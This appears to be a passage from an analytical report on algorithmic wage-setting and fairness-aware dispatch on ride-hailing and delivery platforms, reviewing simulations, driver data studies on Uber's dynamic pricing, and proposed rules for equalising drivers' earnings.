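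Priority can also depend on the quality of a driver's work. *More Than a Match* (Chen and Sun, 2025) studied a Chinese cargo platform that favours drivers with better ratings, longer experience and higher scores for past behaviour. Favoured drivers earned about 15% more per hour, and customers were more likely to accept them. The case for rewarding these drivers is stronger than the case for rewarding long hours, because customers get better service from the drivers who earn more, although new drivers have had no time to build up experience.

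In Chen and Sun's simulation, random assignment reduced the cargo platform's commission revenue by about 3.5%. Increasing the priority given to high-score drivers also reduced revenue beyond a certain point, because too many low-score drivers stopped working. Platform X may have less reason to worry about this, since it would lose only about a tenth of its driving hours if all its low-score drivers left.

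## Pay and orders set from a worker's past acceptances

Drivers on Platform X can look up the score that gives them priority and work out how much another night shift would add to it. A platform can also learn about its workers from the jobs they accept and refuse many times a day. If a courier accepts a 20-minute delivery for $5, their reservation wage for that delivery, the lowest pay they would take, is $5 or less. A courier who refuses it wants more, at least at that hour and in that place. A platform whose software maximises profit has a reason to use this information, because it could have kept any pay above the reservation wage. It can use the information to personalise pay and to decide who gets which orders.

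### Two couriers and two days

Suppose customers pay 15 for a delivery, and a platform has one delivery a day for each of two new couriers, E and F. E will accept no less than 6 per delivery, and F no less than 10. The platform knows that half of all couriers are like E and half are like F, but it can't tell which is which.

If the platform keeps no records, it does best to offer both couriers 10 every day. Both accept, and it keeps 5 on each delivery, or 10 a day. If it offered 6, only E would accept, and the platform would keep 9 a day.

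If the platform does keep records, it can start by offering both couriers 6. E accepts and F refuses, so the platform keeps 9 on the first day, 1 less than before. But its records now show that only E will work for 6. On the second day it offers E 6 and F 10, both accept, and it keeps 9 + 5 = 14.

E could do better by refusing the first offer. The platform would then have two refusals and no new information, so it would offer both couriers 10 on the second day. E would earn 10 for one delivery instead of 12 for two. Because E values the time and effort of each delivery at 6, refusing the first offer leaves E 4 ahead, while accepting both leaves E with no gain. Economists call it the ratchet effect when workers hold back because showing what they are willing to do would worsen their later terms.

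| Totals over two days | E earns | F earns | Platform keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Records, E accepts a first offer of 6 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| Records, E refuses a first offer of 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Records, E accepts a first offer of 8 | 14 | 10 | 21 |

A platform that expects E to bluff shouldn't try the low offer, because it would end up with 10 instead of 20. But bluffing costs E a day's pay. Suppose E needs money now and values tomorrow's gains only half as much as today's. A first offer of 8 is then as good to E as holding out for 10 tomorrow. E accepts, and the platform still does better than it would without records. It can learn most cheaply about workers who need money straight away, or who don't know that it records their answers.

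Bluffing also fails if refusing jobs leads to fewer offers, as many drivers fear it does. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for the British trade union federation TUC, describes an Uber driver in London who has six seconds to decide on each job and believes he will get less work if he refuses too many. Another driver accepts nearly every job, including a 240-mile return trip for £90, because he assumes someone else will if he doesn't.

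### A simulated platform in Hong Kong

A courier may turn down a job because of rain or a steep hill, so a platform can learn little from a single refusal and needs averages over many offers. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Order Assignment and Payment Setting on Food-Delivery Platforms*, Zhao and Li simulated a platform that keeps such averages and learns by trial and reward how to use them. The simulation uses orders from real food-delivery data in Hong Kong.

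At each step, the software decides which orders to bundle, which courier to offer them to and how much to pay. It has each courier's location, current orders and remaining capacity. Zhao (2025) explains in *Algorithmic Discrimination in On-Demand Food-Delivery Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that storing every past answer would take too much data, so the software keeps two averages for each courier, the pay per minute of accepted offers and the pay per minute of refused offers. If a courier has accepted offers averaging HK$2.00 a minute and refused offers averaging HK$1.40, the midpoint of HK$1.70 is a rough guide to their reservation wage. Each simulated courier has such a wage, which the software has to infer. The higher it is, the less likely the courier is to accept a given offer.

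Zhao uses two learners. The first estimates the long-term reward of giving each order to each courier, and a matching step then picks the set of pairs with the highest total, much as DiDi's system does. The second sets the pay for each pair, using the first learner's estimates to evaluate changes in pay. Zhao trains the two in turns because, when both change at once, it is hard to tell which caused a better or worse result.

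At peak hours, choosy couriers (those with high reservation wages) delivered more orders per hour than easy-going ones and were paid more for each minute of delivery. They still earned less per hour because their trips were much shorter. As a hypothetical example, five trips of 6 minutes at HK$2.00 a minute bring in HK$60, while three trips of 15 minutes at HK$1.60 a minute bring in HK$72.

Zhao and Li attribute this to the risk of refusal. Long trips bring in the most revenue, and customers cancel if no courier confirms their order in time. The software therefore offers the long trips to couriers who are likely to accept them. It developed this preference through training for profit, without anyone programming it. *Discriminatory Order Assignment and Payment-Setting on Food-Delivery Platforms*, a longer version of the study, reports the same pattern.

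Which couriers the software treats unfairly depends on the standard. Choosy couriers earn less per active hour, but easy-going couriers earn less per minute of delivery, so they do worse by Zhao and Li's standard of equal pay for equal work.

Some of this would happen even if the platform inferred nothing from couriers' past acceptances. Couriers who refuse more offers will do less work under almost any dispatch rule. Zhao (2026) acknowledges in *Towards Fairness in Transportation Gig Markets* that their higher pay per minute may also come from turning down badly paid offers.

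In records from Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, Zhao found that couriers with high refusal rates received more offers but did less work overall. Zhao suspects that platforms prefer couriers who are willing to work for less. But couriers with high refusal rates could receive more offers because refusing an order leaves them free for the next one, and they could do less work because they turn it down. The records don't include pay, so they can't show whether Meituan pays couriers differently for the same job.

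### When couriers may withhold their history

European data protection law lets people withdraw their consent to the use of their personal data. *The Impacts of Data Privacy Regulations on Food-Delivery Platforms* (Zhao and Li, 2025) simulates couriers who have a similar right. At the start of each period, a courier can work and share their history of acceptances and refusals, work without sharing it, or stay at home for a fixed payoff. In the comparison case, couriers can still stay at home, but those who work must share their history.

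During training, the platform first learns how to respond to any mix of couriers who share and couriers who don't. Its policy then stays fixed while the couriers learn from experience which choice earns them the most. The results below come from a poster by Zhao, also titled *Towards Fairness in Transportation Gig Markets*.

| Result | Couriers must share | Couriers may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Platform profit | HK$11,170 | HK$12,310 |
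| Couriers who work | 72.84% | 90.64% |
| Orders served | 45.57% | 57.18% |
| Average delivery time | 21.17 minutes | 20.70 minutes |
| Late orders | 6.45% | 5.72% |

The software can't easily distinguish between couriers who withhold their history, so it gives them similar amounts of work, and their total earnings hardly depend on their reservation wage. Among couriers who share their history, the choosy ones still get less work and earn less. The right to withhold therefore brings in choosy couriers who would otherwise not have worked, and the platform can serve more orders.

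In the two-day example, the easy-going courier gained by hiding information, because the platform used it to cut pay. In the Hong Kong simulation, the choosy couriers gain instead, because the platform uses histories mostly to decide who gets the work.

The platform's profit rises by 10% on 25% more orders, so it makes about 12% less on each order. Although the platform earns more when couriers can withhold their data, in the simulation it doesn't stop using the data voluntarily, because its training takes the couriers' choices as given. The software learns to get the most out of whoever is at work, but doesn't account for how its own behaviour keeps others at home. A real company that watches its workforce for months might notice this effect, and would then have less to gain from a rule letting couriers withhold data. The model covers only one platform and short periods, such as an hour.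 Zhao plans to study longer periods, couriers who use several platforms, and the loopholes that a company might find in such a rule.

### Drivers who compare their work to gambling

The legal scholar Veena Dubal gave the practice its best-known name, algorithmic wage discrimination. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) draws on her several years of fieldwork among ride-hailing drivers in California organising for better conditions. She defines the term as paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using ever-changing formulas based on detailed data about location, behaviour, supply, demand or other factors. The definition includes decisions about who gets which job, because these also determine what a worker earns in an hour.

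Dubal compares the practice to price discrimination, in which a shop charges each customer the most they will pay. She objects partly because pay can be very low, but mostly because workers can't predict it. Drivers liked choosing their own hours, but still thought of their earnings as an hourly wage and expected more work to bring more money. They usually worked towards an income target, and the time needed to reach it kept changing, according to a passage Nolan quotes in *Wage-Setting Algorithms Are an Abomination*. Those who depended most on the income often compared the work to gambling.

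In 2025, San Francisco Public Press reported that 78% of drivers in a survey of 2,552 Uber drivers in the United States agreed that driving for Uber felt like gambling. Two labour groups ran the survey and recruited drivers through Facebook advertisements. Uber called the sample unrepresentative, partly because it left out many people who drive only a few hours a week.

Dubal doubts that disclosure would solve the problem, because the formulas change constantly and drivers have little power to act on what they learn. She therefore proposes a ban that workers can't waive by contract.

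The case for a ban depends on how much of the practice it would cover. Dubal's definition includes even a surge fare that every driver in the area can get. Her fieldwork is good evidence that variable pay makes drivers' lives harder, but drivers can't observe how Uber calculates their offers. She is careful about this, writing that firms can pay workers "perhaps" as little as the system determines they will accept.

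### British drivers before and after dynamic pricing

Uber's drivers in the United Kingdom used to get a fixed share of each fare, most recently 75%. Uber announced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the country by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip and doesn't tell drivers what the passenger paid. Binns and colleagues worked around this by using drivers' legal right to a copy of their own data. Through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, 258 drivers supplied records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

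Average pay per logged-in hour, adjusted for inflation but before drivers' costs, fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Pay per hour between accepting a job and dropping off the passenger fell only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the loss came from more time spent waiting for jobs. Dividing the first measure by the second suggests that the share of logged-in time spent on jobs, including the drive to the pickup, dropped from about 60% to 53%. Drivers told Binns and colleagues that Uber had recruited too many people, which would lengthen waits under any pay formula.

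The change in Uber's take rate is easier to attribute to the new system, because a fixed 25% became a rate that varies from trip to trip. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The mean take rate stayed at 25%, as Uber had claimed, while the median rose to 29%.

The mean take rate doesn't show the full change because Uber takes a larger percentage of expensive trips. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The mean take rate is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. On trips where Uber took a larger share, passengers paid more per minute and drivers earned less.

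To study inequality, Binns and colleagues looked at 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before and the year after the change. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 drivers worse off and 21 better off. The two subgroups had earned similar amounts before the change. Their pay then diverged, but the gap narrowed towards the end of 2024.

This is weaker evidence of growing inequality than it looks. Sorting drivers by whether their pay later rose or fell will produce two groups whose pay moves apart, even if the differences are only luck. Comparing the Gini coefficient for all 114 drivers in each year would be a better test. The result does show that the average loss didn't come from a few drivers with very bad years, since four in five lost something.

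Binns and colleagues also tested whether experience still helped drivers predict their pay. They trained a statistical model on more than 60 variables for each trip, such as distance, duration and time of day, and scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 for 2023. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 for 2024, so the new system followed patterns that drivers could in principle learn.

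If the variables behind that last score describe the trip and not the driver, only about 11% of the variation in pay is left for everything else, including any personal differences. Those differences could still matter to drivers. Most of the variation in pay is between short and long trips, so a system could pay one driver 10% less than another for every trip and barely affect the score.

The drivers volunteered through a group that campaigns for them, and Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the country. Because demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed during the same period, Binns and colleagues don't claim that dynamic pricing caused the changes in pay and waiting time.

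### Sherman's trip histories

Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) describes an analysis by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School. He studied nine years of data from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, who had completed about 50,000 trips. About a decade ago, Uber kept no more than 20% of their fares, and their pay rose and fell with what passengers paid. This link weakened in 2019, when Uber cut pay, and weakened further from 2022, when Uber started to set each fare and each driver's pay individually under a system called upfront pricing. Sherman found that by 2026 Uber kept more than half of the fare in some cities.

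Uber rejects Sherman's estimates, and said in January 2026 that it had kept 21% of fares on average in the third quarter of 2025. Part of the gap arises because Uber subtracts insurance and third-party fees before it calculates its share. If a driver got $20 of a $40 fare, and insurance and fees took $11.60, Uber would count the remaining $8.40, or 21%, as its share, while Sherman would count $20, or 50%.

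The dispute therefore depends on whether the insurance charge reflects a real cost. In *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*, Sellers (2026) reports that Sherman compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver on the same 60-mile route. Uber's stated insurance and operating costs ranged from $13.75 to $50 per trip. They were higher when the passenger paid more and when the driver got less, and the day, time and type of service didn't explain the range.

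Sellers concludes that the algorithm is pricing workers instead of risk, but the comparison can't show that because it involves only one worker. It does suggest that the charge doesn't follow the cost of insuring each trip. Uber states that the amount is "not specifically tied to per-trip insurance costs", according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026).

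Larger samples also show lower pay, though the drop is smaller. *FairFare* (2025) collected 76,625 rides by 45 drivers from 2017 to 2024 and found an average take rate of 30%, which combines trips from before and after upfront pricing. *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates July 2025 Update* (2025), by the American workers' rights group NELP, reports that the average Uber driver's weekly earnings fell from $531 in 2023 to $513 in 2024, though weekly earnings also depend on hours driven.

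### Whether offers depend on the driver

To prove that a platform personalises pay, researchers have to compare what it would pay different drivers for the same job at the same moment. Lower pay, a higher take rate and unpredictable earnings are not enough, because a platform could produce all three while still offering the same sum to any driver in the same situation. To prove that the platform infers reservation wages (the lowest pay each driver would accept), researchers also have to link the differences in pay to the offers each driver accepted or declined in the past.

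Drivers have put several phones on one table with the Uber app open and found that Uber offered them different pay for the same ride. Tests with Lyft's app gave similar results, according to San Francisco Public Press. This is the most direct public evidence that pay can differ between drivers, since they were all the same distance from the passenger. It doesn't show why pay differs, because offers may change within seconds, and *FairFare* notes that Uber acknowledges on its website that it may test different pricing. A stronger experiment would pair many drivers who often decline offers with drivers who accept most of them, repeat the test at different times and places, and check whether the drivers who accept most offers consistently get lower ones.

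Jyotsana Kala, a doctoral student in economics at the University of California, Irvine, has used data on Uber drivers in the United States to study whether the jobs they accepted in the past affect their pay. The public seminar abstract for her *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2026) describes a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in groups that have already switched to a new system with changes over the same period in groups that haven't yet switched. This helps to separate the effect of the switch from general trends. Kala finds that after Uber moved to algorithmic pay in 2022, average earnings per trip fell and pay became more personalised and more unequal. Drivers who refused fewer jobs lost more per trip. She interprets this as a sign that Uber used drivers' responses to learn the lowest pay they would accept and adjusted its offers.

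The pattern fits the two-day example well, but it could also arise if every driver got the same offers. Suppose each trip used to pay 10, and the new system offers everyone trips at 5, 8 and 11. A driver who accepts them all now averages 8, and one who refuses the trips at 5 averages 9.50. The driver who refuses less has lost more per trip, even though pay isn't personalised. Kala's finding that pay became more personalised would rule this out if it came from comparing offers for equivalent trips, including offers that drivers refused.

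The British data point slightly the other way. Among the 114 drivers in the study by Binns and colleagues, those whose hourly pay held steady or rose had tended to accept more jobs. The difference was small, and drivers may accept more because they get better offers. Accepting more can also reduce waiting, so a driver could earn less per trip but more per hour.

Uber denies that it personalises pay. In a 2021 letter that Dubal quotes, it called suggestions of variable pricing based on user profiles "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". She adds that outsiders can't check whether this is true. Uber rejected the claim again in 2025 and said it doesn't punish drivers for turning down trips. In the drivers' survey, 73% of those who had refused low-paying rides said they then got fewer offers or were offered only other low-paying rides. These reports can't establish whether Uber punishes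 refusals, because drivers can easily mistake a quiet half-hour for a punishment.

Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, telling investors in February 2024 that the company was working on "targeting of different trips to different drivers", based on their preferences or behaviour, which is close to what critics suspect. This doesn't necessarily contradict the denial, because Uber could use past behaviour to choose which driver sees a trip and still pay any driver the same for it. Some drivers might benefit, for example by getting more trips towards home. But the Hong Kong simulation shows that selecting trips this way can also create gaps in earnings, so a denial limited to pay per trip leaves much of the concern unanswered.

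### Shorter waits, lower fares and more workers

The main argument for algorithmic pay is that it helps a platform fill more jobs at a lower cost. Kala finds that the switch reduced passengers' fares and the time drivers spent waiting between trips. Shorter waits could make up for some of the lower pay. If pay per trip falls by 5% and a driver completes 5% more trips an hour, hourly earnings barely change, although the driver burns more fuel. In the United Kingdom, fares and waiting times rose after the change. Kala's design is better suited to isolating the effect of the new system, but the results come from different countries, where Uber may have used different formulas.

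Personalised pay can also create work for people who would otherwise have none. In the two-day example, suppose customers pay 13 for a delivery instead of 15. A platform without records does best to offer 6, because it then keeps 7 a day from E, compared with 6 a day if it paid both couriers 10. F never gets an acceptable offer. With records, the platform can pay E 6 and F 10 on the second day and keep 7 + 3 = 10. F gets a job, another customer gets a delivery, and E earns the same as before. But F is no better off than at home, because the pay only just covers F's reservation wage.

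The Hong Kong simulation gives the opposite result, with more couriers working when they can keep their histories private. There, the platform responds to choosy couriers mainly by giving them less work, and some of them leave. In the example, the platform offers F more money. Letting a platform use workers' past answers can therefore bring more people into work or drive them away, depending on which response earns the platform more.

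## Dispatch rules that count what each worker has earned

A platform can use its records of workers to lower their pay, as in the example of couriers E and F, or to make their incomes more equal. Dispatch software already scores each pair of worker and job, and the score can include how much the worker has earned so far. The "poorest" rule in the grid city was a crude version of this, sending whichever nearby driver had earned the least. Since 2019, researchers have designed rules that weigh past earnings against fares and pickup distances. Later rules also account for where each trip will leave the driver.

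### Equal income per active hour

One match can't be fair to every driver, because only one of them gets the trip. Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, therefore aimed for fairness over weeks of matches, so that a driver can make up for a bad day later. Their standard is equal income per active hour:

$$\frac{U_i}{\Lambda_i} = \frac{U_j}{\Lambda_j} \quad \text{for all drivers } i \text{ and } j$$

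Here $U_i$ is driver $i$'s income so far and $\Lambda_i$ is the time that driver has been active. Sühr and colleagues measure income in kilometres, as the length of the trip minus the distance driven to the pickup, so a 9 km trip with a 2 km pickup counts as 7 km.

They tested several rules on a month of records from a taxi company in a large Asian city, with 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. The company sent the nearest free taxi, and drivers were busy only about 20% of the time. The lower-earning half of drivers got 28% of all income. Some of this gap came from differences in working time, but hourly incomes were also unequal, with a standard deviation of about 41% of the average.

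The most direct rule assigns requests every 90 seconds, starting with the driver who has the lowest hourly income. That driver gets the request that would earn them the most, as long as the trip is longer than the drive to the pickup. The driver with the next-lowest income then gets the best remaining request, and so on.

The other rules consider all the requests in a round together. They give each pair of driver $i$ and request $j$ a cost, and choose the set of pairs with the lowest total:

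$$\lambda\,\lvert m - r_{ij}\rvert + (1-\lambda)\,d_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the highest hourly income any driver has reached, $r_{ij}$ is the hourly income driver $i$ would have after taking the request, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance to the pickup. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much equality counts relative to distance. Sühr and colleagues also tried a version that compares total incomes instead of hourly ones. The table shows how each rule's results differed from those of sending the nearest taxi.

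| Rule | Drivers' total income | Inequality of hourly income | Total pickup distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest hourly income first | −41.9% | −96.9% | +193.5% |
| Pickup distance only (λ = 0) | +1.0% | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Distance and hourly equality (λ = 0.5) | +1.0% | −0.8% | −4.4% |
| Hourly equality only (λ = 1) | −2.7% | +444.1% | +12.8% |
| Equality of total income only (λ = 1) | +0.3% | −6.6% | −1.3% |

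The first rule made hourly incomes nearly equal but low. The median drive to a pickup rose from 1.0 to 3.9 km, and even the median driver's income fell by 38%. The longer pickups caused almost all of the loss. Its size depends on the assumption that an empty kilometre costs a driver as much as a paid kilometre earns. If an empty kilometre cost a third as much, the same matches would reduce total income by about 12%.

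The balanced rule (λ = 0.5) avoided these losses but hardly reduced inequality. Inequality was slightly higher than under the rule that considers only distance, so the balanced rule's small gains probably came from considering each round's requests together, not from the fairness term.

The rule that aimed only for hourly equality made hourly incomes far more unequal. A trip worth 10 raises a driver's hourly income by about 1 if the driver has 10 active hours, but by only about 0.1 if the driver has 100. The software could therefore get more drivers close to the target by giving trips to newcomers, while drivers with many active hours got almost nothing. The target $m$ also stayed too high after a driver with a very high hourly income logged off. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing drivers only with the best-paid driver who is currently free.

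Equalising total income gave the best result that left neither side worse off. It reduced inequality in total income by 13% and also shortened pickups, although Sühr and colleagues attribute this to where drivers happened to end up in this dataset.

### A bonus for low earners

Sühr's rules replace the platform's way of scoring pairs. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* instead adds one term to the score the platform already uses:

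$$s'(i,a) = s(i,a) + \delta\,(\bar z - z_i)\,R(i,a)$$

The existing score $s(i,a)$ for giving job $a$ to driver $i$ may include a learned value function. $R(i,a)$ is the income from the job, and $z_i$ is the driver's income so far divided by the highest income in the fleet. The extra term, scaled by the weight $\delta$, is a bonus for drivers whose $z_i$ is below the average $\bar z$ and a penalty for those above it.

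In the earlier example of drivers A and B, each order pays 10, and the score is 9 if A takes it and 7 if B does, because B is farther away. A gets the first order. A's scaled income is then 1, B's is 0 and the average is 0.5. With $\delta = 0.3$, the scores for the second order are:

- A: 9 + 0.3 × (0.5 − 1) × 10 = 7.5
- B: 7 + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0) × 10 = 8.5

B gets the second order. Both have now earned 10, so the extra term is zero and A gets the third. Before the fourth, A has earned 20 and B 10. A scores 8.25 and B 7.75, so A gets it. A ends with 30 and B with 10, and the four orders yield 34 after pickup costs. If $\delta$ is above 0.4, B also gets the fourth order, both drivers earn 20 and the yield falls to 32. If $\delta$ is below 0.2, A gets all four orders.

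A second version gives bonuses but no penalties. Kumar and colleagues proved that this version gives a below-average earner the request they most prefer, unless another below-average earner could also take it. The proof assumes that each vehicle takes one request at a time and that $\delta$ is large enough. In their tests, this version also lost fewer trips than the one with penalties, though that one could make incomes more equal.

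The tests used a day of Manhattan taxi requests and 1,000 vehicles that could carry several passengers at once. "Income" was the number of requests a vehicle served, regardless of fare. Kumar and colleagues added the bonus to four existing dispatch systems and looked for settings that kept the share of requests served above 95% of its original level. Incomes became more equal in three of the four systems. The bonus had no effect in the fourth, where each vehicle chose its own requests, because the bonus only works if a central system compares drivers. It raises or lowers the value of all of one driver's options in proportion, so the driver's best option stays the same.

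The platform can change $\delta$ at any time without retraining its software. Kumar and colleagues combined the driver bonus with a similar one for passengers in poorly served areas and tried 175 settings. Fifteen of them, all with small weights, improved both the share of requests served and all four measures of fairness. But with so many settings and a single day of data, some of these improvements could be luck.

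### The cost of ignoring the destination

Kumar and colleagues' bonus counts the income from the current trip but not what the driver is likely to earn afterwards, so it can widen the earnings gap it is meant to close. Suppose driver J has earned 50 today and driver K has earned 60. One request pays 20 and ends in a suburb with no work for the next hour. The other pays 12 and ends in the centre, where a driver can expect two more trips at 12 each.

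A rule meant to help J right away will offer J the trip that pays 20. An hour later, J has earned 70 and K has earned 96. If J had taken the lower-paying trip and K the one that pays 20, J would have earned 86 and K 80.

Kumar and colleagues expected such cases to be rare, but *Learning to Assign* (Shi, Tong and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a simulated driver's day. Under Sühr's rule, the driver took a long, well-paid trip to a remote area. This raised their hourly earnings, so the rule gave them low priority just when they needed a trip back.

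### LAF and the drivers' hourly earnings

Shi and colleagues designed a system called LAF (Learning to Assign with Fairness) to deal with this problem. It scores driver-order pairs much as DiDi's system does, using a learned value for each location. It also directs idle drivers to higher-value areas, taking into account how far they have to drive.

LAF accounts for fairness only when matching drivers with requests, not in the learned values. The matching algorithm starts with a few pairs and moves requests between drivers whenever this raises the total score. LAF rejects a move if it would leave the hourly earnings of two of the drivers involved too far apart.

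Before comparing drivers, LAF adjusts their earnings for the time of day:

$$F_w = \frac{\sum_t u_w(t)/\xi(t)}{\sum_t a_w(t)}$$

For driver $w$ in batch $t$, $u_w(t)$ is income and $a_w(t)$ is 1 if the driver is active and 0 if not. The divisor $\xi(t)$ is the median driver's earnings in that hour. A driver who makes 12 in an hour when the median is 10 scores 1.2, while one who makes 12 when the median is 16 scores 0.75. Night drivers can therefore earn less than rush-hour drivers without the difference counting as unfair.

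Shi and colleagues tested LAF on 21 days of simulated operation in three cities. Their inequality measure adds up, on a logarithmic scale, how far each driver's adjusted earnings fall below those of the best-paid driver. Compared with a rule that sends the nearest car, LAF reduced weekday inequality by 46% in the largest city and 80% in another, and drivers' total earnings were 18% and 28% higher. LAF was almost as fast as the simple rules, whereas Sühr's optimisation could take up to about nine times as long.

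The increases in earnings are much larger than those DiDi measured in real cities, perhaps because Shi and colleagues compared LAF with weaker rules. LAF also directed idle drivers, which the other rules didn't do, so some or most of the improvement in equality could have come from moving drivers to busier places rather than from the fairness check.

### Training on the lowest-paid drivers

*Optimizing Long-Term Efficiency and Fairness in Ride-Hailing* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2022) made fairness part of the learning process. Its system treats each driver as a separate decision-maker. Every two minutes, each idle driver's software uses data on nearby drivers and orders, the driver's own income, and the average and lowest incomes in the area to select an order to take or a neighbouring area to move to.

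The training objective combines the income of the worst-off driver with the income of the whole fleet:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_i \Big[(1-\lambda)\,J_i(\pi) + \lambda \sum_j J_j(\pi)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the drivers' decision rules and $J_i$ is driver $i$'s expected income at the end of the period. If $\lambda$ is 1, only total income counts, and if it is 0, only the lowest income counts, which is max-min fairness.

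Training alternates between two steps. The first simulates a period and finds out who earned the least. The second adjusts all the drivers' decision rules in the direction that would have raised the lowest income and the total income, in proportion to their weights. A single driver may have done badly by chance, so Sun and colleagues used the lowest-paid tenth of drivers instead. Because every driver's rules are adjusted to raise the lowest incomes, a well-paid driver's software can learn to leave an order to someone else. If two drivers in the same area choose the same order, the one who has earned less gets it, even in the version trained only for total income.

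They simulated 500 drivers using order records from New York and the Chinese cities of Haikou and Chengdu. The results below are for four hours of a New York morning.

| System | Total fares | Average income, lowest-paid tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fares in each batch | 104,179 | 5.8 |
| Fares and lowest income in each batch | 103,894 | 33.2 |
| Planning ahead, no fairness rule | 134,303 | 30.3 |
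| LAF | 149,952 | 92.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, total income only (λ = 1) | 165,328 | 103.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, lowest income only (λ = 0) | 163,339 | 130.1 |

The version trained only for total income did better for the lowest-paid tenth than LAF, which has an explicit fairness check. When drivers coordinate well, fewer get stuck without work. Training for the lowest income instead of total income raised pay for the lowest-paid tenth by another 26% and reduced total fares by only 1.2%.

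That switch didn't always matter as much. Around noon in New York, it raised pay for the lowest-paid tenth by only 1% and reduced total fares by 2%. In Chengdu, where orders were spread more evenly across the city, the two versions also gave similar results. Maximizing the lowest income seems to help most when some drivers would otherwise spend hours far from any orders.

The gains for drivers are also somewhat overstated, because income here includes only fares. Drivers pay for the fuel when the system sends them across the city for a trip, and neither the training nor the results subtract that cost.

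### Moving idle drivers in RideSkill

*RideSkill* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these systems, separates the effect of moving idle drivers from that of an earnings bonus. It uses a large language model to write and improve dispatch programs for shared rides. It uses the model only during development, so the finished programs can run quickly.

One of these programs moves idle vehicles towards areas where it predicts demand. To avoid the crowding that cruising probably caused in the grid city, it assigns vehicles one at a time. After sending a vehicle to an area, it lowers that area's predicted demand before assigning the next.

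RideSkill can also multiply each vehicle's scores by a factor based on its income:

$$\beta_i = e^{-\rho z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is how many standard deviations the vehicle's income is above the fleet average, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\rho = 0.25$, the rule multiplies the scores of a vehicle one standard deviation below average by 1.28 and those of a vehicle one standard deviation above average by 0.78.

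Zhao and colleagues tested both methods in five evening scenarios based on Manhattan trips from April 2026, with 800 to 1,200 vehicles. They used the standard deviation to measure the spread between vehicles.

| Method | Spread in orders | Spread in distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.84 | 2,114 m |
| Income factor (ρ = 0.25) | 1.64 | 1,904 m |
| Income factor (ρ = 1) | 1.75 | 1,710 m |
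| Moving idle vehicles | 1.66 | 957 m |
| Both (ρ = 0.25) | 1.63 | 1,057 m |
| Both (ρ = 1) | 1.85 | 1,119 m |

Moving idle vehicles reduced the spread in orders by about 10%, roughly as much as the weaker income factor did. Combining the two added almost nothing, and a strong income factor cancelled the improvement. This may be because scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by more than 1 lowers it further. A low-earning driver can then become less likely to get a poorly suited order, even if it would be better than no order.

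The spread in distance fell by more than half when idle vehicles moved, but this is weak evidence about pay. If total distance includes empty driving, it would become more equal simply because idle vehicles were now moving. Zhao and colleagues didn't report the spread in income for these tests, so the number of orders is better evidence about pay.

Moving drivers also requires their cooperation. Many choose where to wait, and they can easily ignore a suggestion to drive several kilometres without pay. Zhao and colleagues accept that some platforms can't control where vehicles go, and see the income factor as more useful on those platforms. In their tests without repositioning, the income factor narrowed the gaps and had almost no effect on the platform's overall results.

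### From simulators to real fleets

All five systems were tested in simulators, mostly with records of real trips. The papers report no live trials and don't name a platform that uses any of these systems. Shi and colleagues offer LAF as a guide for practical use, while Kumar and colleagues warn against using their bonus without first testing its effects on drivers' livelihoods.

Adding a bonus like Kumar's to a system such as DiDi's would require little new software, because DiDi already scores pairs centrally and knows what each driver has earned. A live trial would be harder to design, because DiDi's method of switching between systems every three hours wouldn't suit a rule that evens out income over weeks. The rule would need to run continuously for weeks, perhaps in some cities and not in others.

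### Whether equal income weakens the reward for good work

The main objection to these rules is that people may work less, or less well, if the software makes up for low earnings. This applies most clearly to rules that equalise total income. Sühr and colleagues tested one such rule, which gave priority to whoever had earned the least overall. After a month, drivers' total incomes were almost the same, but those who had been active longer earned less per hour. In a real city, this would have given many of them good reason to log off early.

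If dispatch equalizes income per active hour, a driver who works twice as long earns twice as much, but drivers lose the extra pay for working at busy times. LAF's adjustment for the time of day restores that extra pay by comparing drivers with the median for the hour, so rush-hour pay can stay higher.

The objection is weaker when income differences come from luck. Sühr and colleagues assumed that most taxi drivers were similarly skilled, and found no link between a driver's location and the supply of jobs. Drivers in that city could probably have done little to get more work, so making their incomes more equal would have taken away little reward for effort.

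In other cities, a driver may earn more by learning where demand will rise. If a rule fully equalised the incomes of 1,000 drivers, a driver who found a way to earn more would keep only a thousandth of the extra income. Under a modest bonus, the driver would keep much more, because other drivers would get priority only when the scores were close. A platform could also exclude tips and payments for good service from the earnings it counts.

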